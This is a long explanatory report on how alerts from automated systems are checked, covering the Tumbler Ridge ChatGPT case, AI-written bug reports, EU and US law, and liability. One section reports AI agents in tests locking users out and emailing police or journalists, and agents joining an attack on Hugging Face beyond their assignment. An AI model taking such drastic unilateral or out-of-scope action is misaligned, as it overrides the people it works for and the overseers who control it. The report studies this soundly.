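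In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account, and staff reviewed it and banned the user. They considered telling the police but decided against it. On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI contacted the Canadian police only after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

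Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision not to tell the police in a letter to Canada's AI minister, writing that the reviewers had seen no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for a referral (O'Leary, 2026). Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that about a dozen employees examined the messages, which described gun violence over several days. Some wanted to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

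If that account is right, the reviewers verified the alert well enough to ban the user, and some of them saw the danger. The failure came when the company decided what to do, not because each person thought somebody else was handling the alert, so more reviewers would probably not have helped. Outsiders can't easily judge whether OpenAI applied its threshold correctly. When BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* appeared later that month, OpenAI had not shared the messages with the public or the Canadian government.

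The threshold itself was a problem because it required reviewers to judge things they were badly placed to know. They had the conversation, but a user may not mention a date, a target or a weapon. Financial Express reports that local police had been to the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns and had once temporarily removed guns from it. Neither group had the other's information. A referral would have let the police consider both, though nobody can say whether they would have acted on it or prevented the shooting eight months later.

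O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its referral criteria more flexible, so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new rules it would have referred the account. The company also promised to set up a direct contact with Canadian police and to review the thresholds at which its software flags violence. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI found a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed, and it promised to improve that system too. The minister, Evan Solomon, replied that he had "not yet seen a detailed plan" for carrying out the commitments.

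Looser criteria lead to more referrals of people who would never have hurt anyone. Suppose the software flags 100,000 accounts a year and 20 of their owners are planning an attack.

| Reviewers' criteria | Planned attacks referred | Other people referred | Share of referrals that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (80% of real cases, 1% of others) | 16 | About 1,000 | 1.6% |
| Loose (90% of real cases, 3% of others) | 18 | About 3,000 | 0.6% |

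In this invented example, the looser criteria catch two more attackers and send the names of 2,000 more harmless people to the police. Whether that is worth it depends on what the police do next. Most of those 2,000 people will never know if the police start by checking their own records, but the referrals could do a lot of harm if the police send armed officers. Even a records check leaves a name in a police file, and people who fear this may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts they want help with. A company should therefore agree with the police on the first step before it makes referrals.

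*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no baseline for the figure. Readers can't tell whether it is a rise, how many conversations the reviewers rejected, or how many referrals the police found useful. The company's first Community Safety Report is due in early 2027, with updates every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. The report would be much more informative if it included those numbers and any rejected alerts that preceded an attack.

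OpenAI has also added responses that don't involve the police. Since July 2026 it has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which someone appears to be fixating on violence. A parent may know things a reviewer doesn't, such as whether there is a gun in the house. But a parent may also be the person in danger, or may not believe the alert.

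OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia sued the company in California in September, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Such pressure could lead AI companies to act like the platforms that report to NCMEC, for which sending a doubtful report is safer than withholding it.

### Who checks a bug report

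Software developers have already had to deal with a flood of doubtful reports of vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. Each report is an alert to the people who maintain the software. The finder can check it before sending it, a paid reviewer called a triager can check it on the way, or the maintainers, who are often volunteers, can check it themselves.

The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, mostly checked vulnerability reports themselves. From 2019 they offered rewards through HackerOne, a company that runs such schemes, and paid out over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. According to curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, the share of reports that were valid fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. Many of the invalid reports were long, confident texts written with AI about flaws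 that didn't exist.

Stenberg wrote in 2025 that three or four members of curl's security team spent between half an hour and a few hours on each report. If each report takes three person-hours, finding one real vulnerability takes 20 hours when 15% of reports are valid and 60 hours when 5% are. The sender needs only a few minutes and could win a reward. Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026 to remove that incentive.

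By April, Stenberg reported that the worthless AI reports had almost disappeared and the valid share had recovered to its earlier level. The end of the rewards may not be the cause, because AI tools for finding bugs had also improved a lot. Reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. The team wasted less time on false reports but had more work overall, because twice as many reports with three times the valid share would mean six times as many real vulnerabilities to fix.

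AI companies that search for vulnerabilities usually say that a person checks the results before they report them. Google said in 2025 that a human expert reviewed findings from Big Sleep, its bug-finding agent, before the company reported them. Anthropic described a similar process in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. The company sent the most severe ones to professional triagers before telling the maintainers. In 89% of the 198 reports they had reviewed by then, the triagers gave exactly the same severity rating as the model. Finding vulnerabilities had become much faster than checking and repairing them, and maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found.

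A vulnerability report is often easier to verify than a picture of a possible gun, because the finder can include a test that makes the program crash. The maintainer can run the test herself, without trusting the finder or the AI. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, encouraged Anthropic to send crashing test cases in bulk without first checking whether each had security implications. That made sense for Mozilla, which has paid security staff who know the code, but it would have overwhelmed a team like curl's.

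But a crash doesn't prove that an attacker could use the flaw, and a finder may not know how the maintainers intend the program to behave. In May 2026 Stenberg described a scan of curl with Mythos that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. As with "verified" in a gun alert, the label didn't guarantee that the findings were correct. His team accepted one, of low severity, and most of the rest were behaviour that curl's documentation already described.

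Software maintainers can object even to a correct report. In late 2025 the volunteers behind FFmpeg, a widely used video program, complained when Google reported a flaw in FFmpeg's code for playing video from a 1990s computer game. They didn't dispute the flaw, but they wanted a company with Google's resources to send a fix with the report. A fix would also make the report easier to check, because it shows the maintainer which lines the finder thinks are wrong.

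### Agents that raise the alarm themselves

In these chains, a person or a company decides where an alert goes, but an AI agent, a program that can use tools such as email to carry out a task, may choose the recipient itself.

In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card describing how it had tested its model Claude Opus 4. Testers put the model in situations where its user was doing something seriously wrong, gave it access to a computer's command line and told it to take initiative. The model frequently took drastic steps, such as locking the user out of systems or emailing journalists and the police. In one test, it wrote to US regulators about a drug company's plan to falsify safety data from a clinical trial.

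The drug company and the plan were invented, so if the email had really gone out, it would have been a false alarm based on documents written to deceive the model. Anthropic wrote in the system card that such reporting might be appropriate in principle, but could go wrong if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information. It advised users to be careful with instructions that invite bold action.

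Anthropic later took a firmer position in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how its model Claude should behave. The company accepted that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders might be justified once other options had run out, but for now it wants Claude to basically rule out doing so without authorisation. Its reasons were that Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

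How often a model contacts outsiders depends heavily on the setting. In 2025 Kushal Agrawal and colleagues tested agents from several developers on staged misconduct and found large differences between model families. Telling the agent to act morally made it more likely to report, while giving it a more complex task, or more tools and a detailed workflow, made it less likely. A low rate in the developer's tests therefore may not hold under the instructions of whoever deploys the agent.

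Agents can also report to someone inside the organisation. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 18 models in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*. In each reporting test, a scripted teammate falsified or hid a result and asked the model to go along. The model passed if it told the person accountable for the result. The five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all scored 100%, while the weakest model scored 38%.

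Those scores don't measure how often a model accuses someone who has done nothing wrong. Every test that counted contained something to report, so a model that accused every teammate would also have done well. A manager deciding whether to trust an agent's reports needs to know the rate of false accusations too.

The flagship models were less reliable when they had to find the problem themselves. In another set of tests, they took over work in which a weaker model had cheated or written a false record. To pass, they had to check the work, repair it and tell the team. They passed 81% of the time, compared with 97% when the work had nothing wrong with it. When the team needed something that was nobody's job, their scores ranged from 54% to 87%. An agent that is very willing to report misconduct can still miss it because it trusts work from an earlier stage.

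Agents may also behave differently outside such tests. Wu and colleagues mention that in July 2026 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though they recognised that this was outside their assignment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents joined partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

For most purposes, an agent should send its suspicions, and the documents behind them, to a named person with the authority to investigate. That person can ask colleagues, open files the agent couldn't see and find out whether there is an innocent explanation. This fails if the named person is committing the fraud, which is the best argument for letting agents contact outsiders. An organisation can deal with much of that risk by giving the agent a second recipient, such as an auditor who doesn't answer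 to the first.

Recipients should also be careful about treating multiple matching reports as stronger evidence than one. If ten copies of the same model read the same invoices and all report fraud, they may all have made the same mistake.

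## What the law requires, and who is liable

Most of the checks described so far exist because a company or a police force chose to have them. The law requires a check in only a few areas, such as airline passenger matches in the EU. Elsewhere, a court usually decides whether somebody should have checked an alert, and it does so years later, after the person flagged has sued.

### Two people before anyone acts

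The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. These include remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page forbids an organisation from acting on such an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

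The recital explaining the rule, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, refers to the significant consequences of an incorrect match. It also allows one of the two people to be the system's operator, and accepts automatic log entries as a record of their checks. A guard and a supervisor who look at the same two photographs and press "confirm" a few seconds apart might therefore comply, even though their checks wouldn't be independent.

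The rule doesn't apply to gun detectors or plate readers, because neither identifies a person by their body. It also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law treats a second verification as disproportionate. An officer can't invoke the exception on the spot, because it has to be set out in law. These authorities are the main users of biometric identification systems, and data protection law already gives private firms few ways to identify strangers by their faces. If many countries use the exception, the rule will mostly apply to organisations that hardly use the technology.

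The European Union has also postponed the rule from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up enforcement authorities. A model already on the market by the new date is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, and the maker can keep selling identical units. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends in August 2030, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). A police force that buys an existing face recognition system in 2027 may therefore not need the second person until 2030.

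### What the vendor owes and what the customer owes

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the right competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Under the two-person rule, the provider must build or specify the measures, and the deployer must supply the two people.

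Article 14 also requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that placing this duty on providers doesn't match the causes of the bias. The provider controls the screen and the instructions. But psychologists have also linked automation bias to tiredness, workload, training, task difficulty and whether people have to answer for their decisions, and the deployer has far more influence over these. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that deployers also have a duty to deal with the bias if courts read Article 26 together with Article 14, although Article 26 doesn't mention it.

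They also see a considerable risk that providers will try to meet the duty just by adding a notice. A company could print "Do not over-rely on this match" under every photograph and consider the duty met, while its customer gives one guard 500 matches a night to check. The experiments on teaching people about automation bias had mixed results, so a notice is unlikely to make up for the workload.

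Breaking the rule can lead to a large fine, but a regulator would struggle to prove that a reviewer wasn't aware of her bias. A single wrong approval wouldn't prove it, because careful reviewers also make mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look at the time stamps on a reviewer's decisions. Time stamps would reveal reviews as short as those at Cigna, but not slow, inattentive ones. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that an inspector can compare a company's documents or cybersecurity with a standard, but can't easily use traditional compliance tests to establish whether human oversight works.

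The Act's two roles, provider and deployer, are also hard to apply when an alert passes through several organisations. Suppose a vendor's staff review face matches from a stadium's cameras, the stadium's control room checks them again, and the police respond. The vendor is the provider and probably also a deployer, because its staff use the system. The stadium is a deployer. The police may be neither, since they only get a phone call. In that case they would be the only party with no duties under the Act, even though they are the ones who act on the alert.

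Police who run their own searches have duties under Article 26. When they search recorded footage for a suspect's face, they must ask a court or a similar authority for approval within 48 hours. They don't need approval to first identify a possible suspect from verifiable facts linked to the offence. They must note each search in the case file, and may not make a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based "solely" on the match.

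The searches that led police to Angela Lipps and Robert Dillon were first identifications, so under these rules the main protection for both people would have been the ban on relying solely on the match. It might not have been enough, because either force could have argued that it had other evidence. Fargo's detective had also compared the photographs himself, and the Jacksonville Beach police had a line-up, although both depended on the same resemblance as the match.

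### When a score is already the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a similar weakness. Noerr's *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score* explains that Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22 makes exceptions for consent, for decisions necessary for a contract, and for decisions that a law authorises. In a chain of companies, each can try to avoid Article 22 by saying that another made the decision.

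The EU's Court of Justice considered that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives lenders a score for how likely someone is to repay. A person who had failed to get a loan asked SCHUFA what lay behind the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. According to the National Law Review, it argued that any harm came from the independent decision of whoever used the score.

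The court disagreed. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to grant, refuse or end a contract. The judges relied on the German court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the score counts as a decision because of this finding.

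In a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the judges also worried about a gap in people's legal protection. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain an automated decision, because it hadn't made one. The bank would be unable to explain the score either, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that, after the judgment, the duty to comply with Article 22 falls on the agency as well as the lender. The court left it to the German judges to decide whether national law contained a valid exception for such scores.

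An alert chain can have the same structure. Suppose a company runs a shared list of suspected shoplifters and sends face matches to guards in hundreds of shops. If the guards throw out almost everyone the software flags, the company may have made an automated decision about each of those people, even though a guard spoke to them. It would then need to qualify for one of the exceptions, explain how the matching works and give people a way to contest the decision. This extrapolates from a case about credit, and a court might not consider being thrown out of a shop significant enough for the rule to apply. Most police work falls under a separate EU directive with its own rule on automated decisions.

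Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could follow Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still break Article 22 of the GDPR. It could appoint a trained reviewer with full authority to reject matches, but if she rarely rejects any, the software may still be making the decisions.

If the software is nearly always right, even a careful reviewer will rarely reject a match, and her decisions will look automatic. Her employer could test her with planted false matches to show a court that her review is real. The EU's passenger units can show this more easily, since they reject about four matches in five.

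The judgment also makes a vendor's legal position depend on how its customers behave. This gives the vendor a reason to ask customers how many alerts they reject, since a customer that has never rejected one probably isn't checking. The arrangement may still seem unfair, because the vendor can't see into every control room.

### A plate that nobody read

In the United States, the main limit on police acting on an alert is the Fourth Amendment, which covers stops and arrests as well as searches. An officer needs reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly and probable cause to arrest them. Judges usually apply these standards after police have acted. The Ninth Circuit's *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014) involved two officers who each left the check to the other.

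At about 11:15 p.m. on 30 March 2009, Denise Green, a 47-year-old with no criminal record, drove her burgundy Lexus past a San Francisco police car fitted with a plate reader. The reader misread her plate, 5SOW350, as 5SOW750, which was on the wanted list.

Before acting on a hit, San Francisco officers were trained to read the plate on the car and then confirm that the police still wanted that plate. Officer Alberto Esparza, in the camera car, couldn't see the plate directly, and the plate reader's photograph was too dark and blurry to read. He and his partner already had a suspect in custody, so he radioed the hit in case someone else could act on it. He described a dark Lexus, read out the plate number and asked the dispatcher to check it. The dispatcher replied that the plate was wanted and belonged to a grey GMC truck. Esparza never said whether he had read the plate on the Lexus himself.

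Sergeant Ja Han Kim heard all this, then saw Green drive past and noticed that the first three characters of her plate matched. He asked Esparza to describe the car again and followed it while he waited for other officers. He stopped right behind it at a red light, with a clear view of the plate, but didn't read the rest of it. He later admitted that if he had read it, he would have had no reasonable suspicion to stop her.

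At least four officers pointed guns at Green, including a shotgun. Kim told her to kneel and handcuffed her, then had to help her up because of her bad knees. The officers searched her and the car and found nothing. Kim checked her full plate number only after the searches, and it belonged to a burgundy Lexus that nobody had reported stolen. Green says she was in handcuffs for at least ten minutes and that the stop lasted 18 to 20 minutes. The city says the stop was much shorter.

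Green sued Kim and the city. The trial judge ruled against her without a jury, which a judge may do only if no reasonable jury could find for the losing side. He thought Kim could reasonably assume that Esparza had read the plate, because Esparza hadn't said otherwise.

The appeals court reversed this. The city accepted that an unconfirmed hit isn't enough for a stop, so the dispute was over who had to confirm it. The city said the officer in the camera car did, while Green said the officer making the stop could reasonably be expected to. Neither could point to a policy that settled the question. The judges held that without one, a jury could find it unreasonable for Kim to treat Esparza's silence as confirmation.

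They also thought the mismatch between the grey truck and the Lexus should perhaps have made Kim look again. The city argued that the mismatch made the Lexus more suspicious, because thieves swap plates to avoid detection. Thieves do swap plates, but the plate reader also made frequent mistakes, and Kim could have found out which had happened by reading four more characters of the plate.

The judges didn't say that Green had won. They left three questions to a jury:

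1. Did Kim have reasonable suspicion to stop her?
2. Did the guns and handcuffs turn the stop into an arrest, for which the police would have needed probable cause?
3. Did the officers use excessive force?

The court also refused, at that stage, to give Kim qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right, and it revived Green's claims against the city. Kim had argued that he wasn't responsible for the guns pointed at Green while she was in handcuffs. The court replied that the only reason he wasn't pointing his own gun was that he was handcuffing her.

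EFF, a digital rights group, said the decision put police on notice that an alert without human verification isn't enough to pull someone over. Police would be wise to read the decision that way, but the court did not need to resolve the point because the city had not contested it.

A written policy might have prevented the stop, but it could also have weakened Green's case against Kim. If the policy had made Esparza responsible for reading the plate, Kim would have had a better argument for trusting him. The judges said that if Esparza had misread the plate and reported it as confirmed, it would "certainly" have been reasonable for Kim to rely on him. In that case, Green would have gone through the same stop. She could have sued Esparza, but she would have had to show that his radio call, not Kim's decision, was responsible for what happened to her.

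### What a relay can and can't pass on

American courts let officers act on requests from other officers without knowing the evidence behind them, because the police couldn't work if every officer had to repeat a colleague's investigation before helping. A guide by the Alameda County District Attorney's Office in California lists wanted flyers, roll-call notices and databases such as NCIC among the "official channels" for these requests.

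The U.S. Supreme Court set the limit in *Whiteley v. Warden* (1971). A Wyoming sheriff had obtained a warrant for two burglary suspects with a complaint that named them but gave no evidence. A police radio bulletin then asked for their arrest, and an officer in another town arrested them. The court said that officers who help to execute a warrant may assume that whoever requested it gave the magistrate enough evidence. But the sheriff hadn't, and the bulletin couldn't supply the missing probable cause, so the arrest was unlawful even though the arresting officer had done nothing unusual.

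In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to brief stops. Police in Ohio had issued a flyer about Thomas Hensley, whom they wanted to question about an armed robbery, and police in Kentucky stopped his car. The court upheld the stop because the Ohio police had reasonable suspicion, whether or not the Kentucky officers knew the grounds for it. Without that suspicion, the stop would have been unlawful, though the officers who made it might still have had a good-faith defence if Hensley had sued them.

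The table puts these cases next to *Green*. It simplifies them, since courts look at all the circumstances.

| What the sender had | What the acting officer heard | Was the stop lawful? | Would the acting officer owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good grounds | A request to stop the person | Yes, if it was no more intrusive than the grounds allowed | No |
| No good grounds | A message that seemed to rest on good grounds | No | Probably not |
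| An unconfirmed plate hit | Nothing about whether anyone had read the plate | Disputed | Possibly, after a jury trial |

In the middle row, a police officer has violated someone's rights but may owe nothing. That person can try to sue the sender. In the western states the Ninth Circuit covers, an official can be liable for setting events in motion if he should have known they would lead others to violate someone's rights. That is easier to prove against a sender who claimed to have verified an alert than against one who clearly marked it unverified.

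An automated alert adds a difficulty that didn't arise in Whiteley or Hensley. The original source is a program, so the only grounds for suspicion are how often its alerts are right. In the earlier example, a match with a high similarity score had a one in 39 chance of being the culprit. If three agencies forward that match without checking it, the chance is still one in 39. An officer can rely on a colleague who has looked into the match, but a colleague who has only forwarded it has added no evidence.

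### When the correction comes too late

A similar problem arises when a database still lists grounds that were once valid but no longer exist. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court considered a warrant that had been recalled but was still in a county's computer.

Bennie Herring went to the sheriff's department in Coffee County, Alabama, in July 2004 to collect something from his impounded truck. An investigator who knew him asked a clerk to look for warrants. She found none in her county, so she phoned neighbouring Dale County, whose database showed one for failing to appear in court. The investigator followed Herring as he drove off, arrested him, and found methamphetamine in his pocket and a pistol in the truck.

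Meanwhile, Dale County's clerk couldn't find the paper warrant. The court had recalled it five months earlier, but nobody had updated the database. She phoned back to warn the investigator after only ten to fifteen minutes, but he had already made the arrest. The clerk caught the mistake, as the safety office did at Kenwood, but the investigator hadn't waited for her answer. The NCIC rules for confirming hits require an officer to wait for an answer before making an arrest.

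Herring asked the courts to exclude the drugs and the gun from his trial. The Supreme Court assumed that the arrest had violated his rights but refused by five votes to four. The majority saw the mistake as isolated negligence by someone who had taken no part in the arrest. It thought evidence should be excluded only to deter deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct, or in some circumstances recurring or systemic negligence. Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in dissent that the risk of losing evidence would give police a reason to keep their databases accurate.

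*Herring* is about what evidence a prosecutor can use at trial. It doesn't decide who has to compensate a person arrested on an old warrant. Excluding evidence also doesn't help someone like Green, because there is usually no evidence to exclude when the person is innocent.

The exception for systemic negligence can discourage departments from checking their records. A department that audits its warrants and finds hundreds of outdated ones has produced evidence against itself, while one that never audits can claim that each mistake is isolated. Judges could reduce this problem by treating the lack of an audit as a sign of recklessness, particularly if a department knows that its records have been wrong before.

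### A reasonable suspicion and a dozen officers

Hasmik Chinaryan's case, *Chinaryan v. City of Los Angeles* (9th Cir. 2024), concerned how police respond to an alert they have good reason to take seriously. An officer relied on a records search that gave a misleading result, though no plate reader was involved.

On Father's Day in 2019, Chinaryan was driving her teenage daughter and a friend home in her husband's black Chevrolet Suburban limousine. Somebody had stolen a very similar limousine two nights before, and police had picked up a signal from its tracking device less than half a mile away. Sergeant Fred Cueto saw Chinaryan's car and checked its plate, which was registered to a Dodge Ram. He concluded that someone had put false plates on a stolen car.

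The officer had read the plate correctly, and the record he received was accurate. But the Department of Motor Vehicles had given Chinaryan's husband plates that differed by one digit from the number in its records. The obvious way to discover the error was to check the vehicle identification number, which officers couldn't do until the car had stopped.

About a dozen officers and a helicopter took part in the stop, although Chinaryan had driven normally for roughly ten minutes with police behind her. Officers pointed guns at or near all three of them, made Chinaryan lie face down on the road for almost three and a half minutes, and handcuffed everyone. Her daughter was so frightened that she urinated on herself. The vehicle identification number showed that the car wasn't stolen, and the police released them after 24 minutes.

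Chinaryan and her passengers accepted that the police had grounds for a brief stop, but sued over how the officers carried it out. The appeals court held that *Green* and an earlier case had already made it clear that officers could be liable for this kind of high-risk stop if they had only a reasonable suspicion that the car was stolen. The individual officers therefore couldn't avoid a trial by claiming qualified immunity. A jury had already rejected the claim that the city failed to train its officers properly, and the court let that verdict stand. One judge dissented in part because she thought the jury's verdict made any mistake about the individual officers harmless.

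The officers had milder options, such as a tactical stop, in which Los Angeles police keep their guns holstered while they take cover behind their car doors, order people out and make them lift their clothing to show they have no weapons at their waists. That would still have been unpleasant for the family, but much less so. A verified alert can justify a stop but not every way of carrying it out, so an alert procedure should specify what officers must check and how much force each result justifies.

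### When an agency or a shop skips the check

A claimant doesn't always have to find the individual who failed to check. In Michigan, the state had removed the check itself.

Between 2013 and 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for benefit fraud. The software compared people's claims with their employers' records and flagged discrepancies. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If the person didn't answer within ten days, the system could determine that they had committed fraud, with no human review. The agency demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took it from wages and tax refunds.

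The agency later reviewed 22,427 cases that the software had decided alone and found that about 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. In another review, of cases in which staff had played some part, about 44% were wrong. The cases may have differed in other ways, so the difference doesn't show how much the staff helped, but 44% is still a poor result for any process with human involvement. As in *Green*, the system also treated silence as an answer, so it didn't distinguish people who hadn't seen the questionnaire from people who had no defence.

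In *Cahoo v. SAS*, people whom the agency had wrongly accused sued agency officials and private contractors that had worked on the system. In 2019 a federal appeals court denied the officials qualified immunity on the main claim, that the state had taken people's property without proper notice or a hearing. The ruling let the claim go forward without deciding who was at fault. To sue the contractors, the claimants also had to argue that a company doing the state's work should answer for it as the state would, because these constitutional rights mostly apply against the government.

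The claimants in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* took a simpler route. They sued the agency itself in state court, so they didn't have to prove which official should have checked their cases. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court held, 4–3, that people could seek damages from the state for violating their rights under its constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that year.

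Regulators can also act without identifying a careless employee. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, announced an order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The company had used facial recognition in hundreds of its shops between 2012 and 2020. When the software matched a customer with someone on a list of suspected shoplifters and troublemakers, it sent an alert to employees' phones. Employees then followed customers around the shop, searched them, told them to leave or called the police.

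The commission alleged that Rite Aid's system had produced thousands of false matches. In five days it generated more than 900 alerts for a single person on the list, in over 130 shops across the country. In another case, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. According to the complaint, Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy, used many poor-quality pictures, barely trained its employees to recognise false matches and generally didn't show them how confident the software was. Employees were well placed to compare faces with the customer in front of them, but the company had given them little reason to doubt the software.

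Rite Aid disagreed with the allegations and said they concerned a pilot programme that it had run in a limited number of shops and ended more than three years earlier. It agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years, and to delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them. If it later uses another automated biometric system, it must test the system, train its staff, tell people when it adds them to a list, and stop using the system if it can't control the risks.

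The order shows companies what a regulator expects before their staff act on a match, but it provided no compensation for the customers whom employees had wrongly accused. The commission acted against Rite Aid, not the companies that supplied the software. One supplier's contract disclaimed any responsibility for the accuracy of the results, and Rite Aid should have taken that as a reason to test them.

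### Who should pay

In the cases, liability fell on different parties in the chain. A legislature writing a rule for alerts, or two organisations writing a contract, could assign liability to the party that acted on the alert, to the party best able to check it, or to all parties jointly.

Making the acting party pay is simple for the person flagged, who knows who handcuffed them. The acting party can also always decline to act, and it controls how much force to use. The strongest objection is that it is the worst placed to improve the detector, and if nobody else pays, the vendor and the control room lose little by forwarding doubtful alerts. Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone raises a related objection, that the officer at the end of the chain may take the blame for a process somebody else designed. In the United States, though, officers rarely pay the damages themselves. The law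 professor Joanna Schwartz found in 2014 that governments had paid more than 99.9% of the damages in a large sample of police cases. A city that pays for its officers' mistakes can demand better alerts from its vendors if someone connects the payouts to the alerts.

Making the party best able to check pay follows an idea that the American judge Learned Hand put into a formula in 1947. Someone is negligent for skipping a precaution if its burden *B* is less than the chance of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

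*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose one plate hit in 100 is a misread that would lead to a stop at gunpoint, and such a stop does $10,000 worth of harm. Reading the whole plate is then worth up to $100 per hit, and it takes Kim a couple of seconds at a red light. These figures are invented, but reading the plate would still be worthwhile if the benefit were 50 times smaller.

The main difficulty is establishing who was best placed to check the alert. In *Green*, each side gave a plausible answer, and the case reached an appeals court five years after the stop. Hindsight can also make a check seem more obvious than it was. Organisations can avoid much of this by deciding in advance who is responsible for each kind of error. The stopping officer would be responsible for a misread plate, as in *Green*, and the agency that keeps the record would be responsible for an old warrant, as in *Herring*. The motor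 vehicle department would be responsible for the error with Chinaryan's plates, but the officers would still be responsible for drawing their guns.

Joint liability helps a person who can't tell which organisation in the chain was at fault. The Kenwood students and Robert Dillon have each sued several organisations at once. Under the GDPR, if several organisations are responsible for harm from the same data processing, each is already liable to the victim for the full harm, and whoever pays can then recover the others' shares. An organisation avoids liability if it proves that it was in no way responsible.

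The strongest objection is that splitting the damages can remove each organisation's reason to check. Suppose checking an alert costs $2 and avoids an average of $5 in damages. A single liable organisation would check. If five organisations expect to split the damages equally, each saves only $1 by checking, so none of them would check even if the others didn't. This differs from the volunteer's dilemma, in which each person would check if nobody else did.

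Courts can restore the incentive by dividing the final bill according to fault. If the organisation that skipped the $2 check has to pay the whole $5, it will do the check. But the court must then decide who should have done it, so joint liability works best when the organisations have already agreed who checks for each error. The person flagged can recover compensation from any of them, and the agreement determines who finally pays.

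Contracts can also undo this arrangement. A vendor may disclaim accuracy, as Rite Aid's did, or require the customer to cover any damages the vendor has to pay. A school that agrees to such a clause may end up paying for mistakes by reviewers it doesn't employ and can't supervise. If it must accept the clause, it should at least get the right to see how many alerts those reviewers pass and to test them with alerts of its own.
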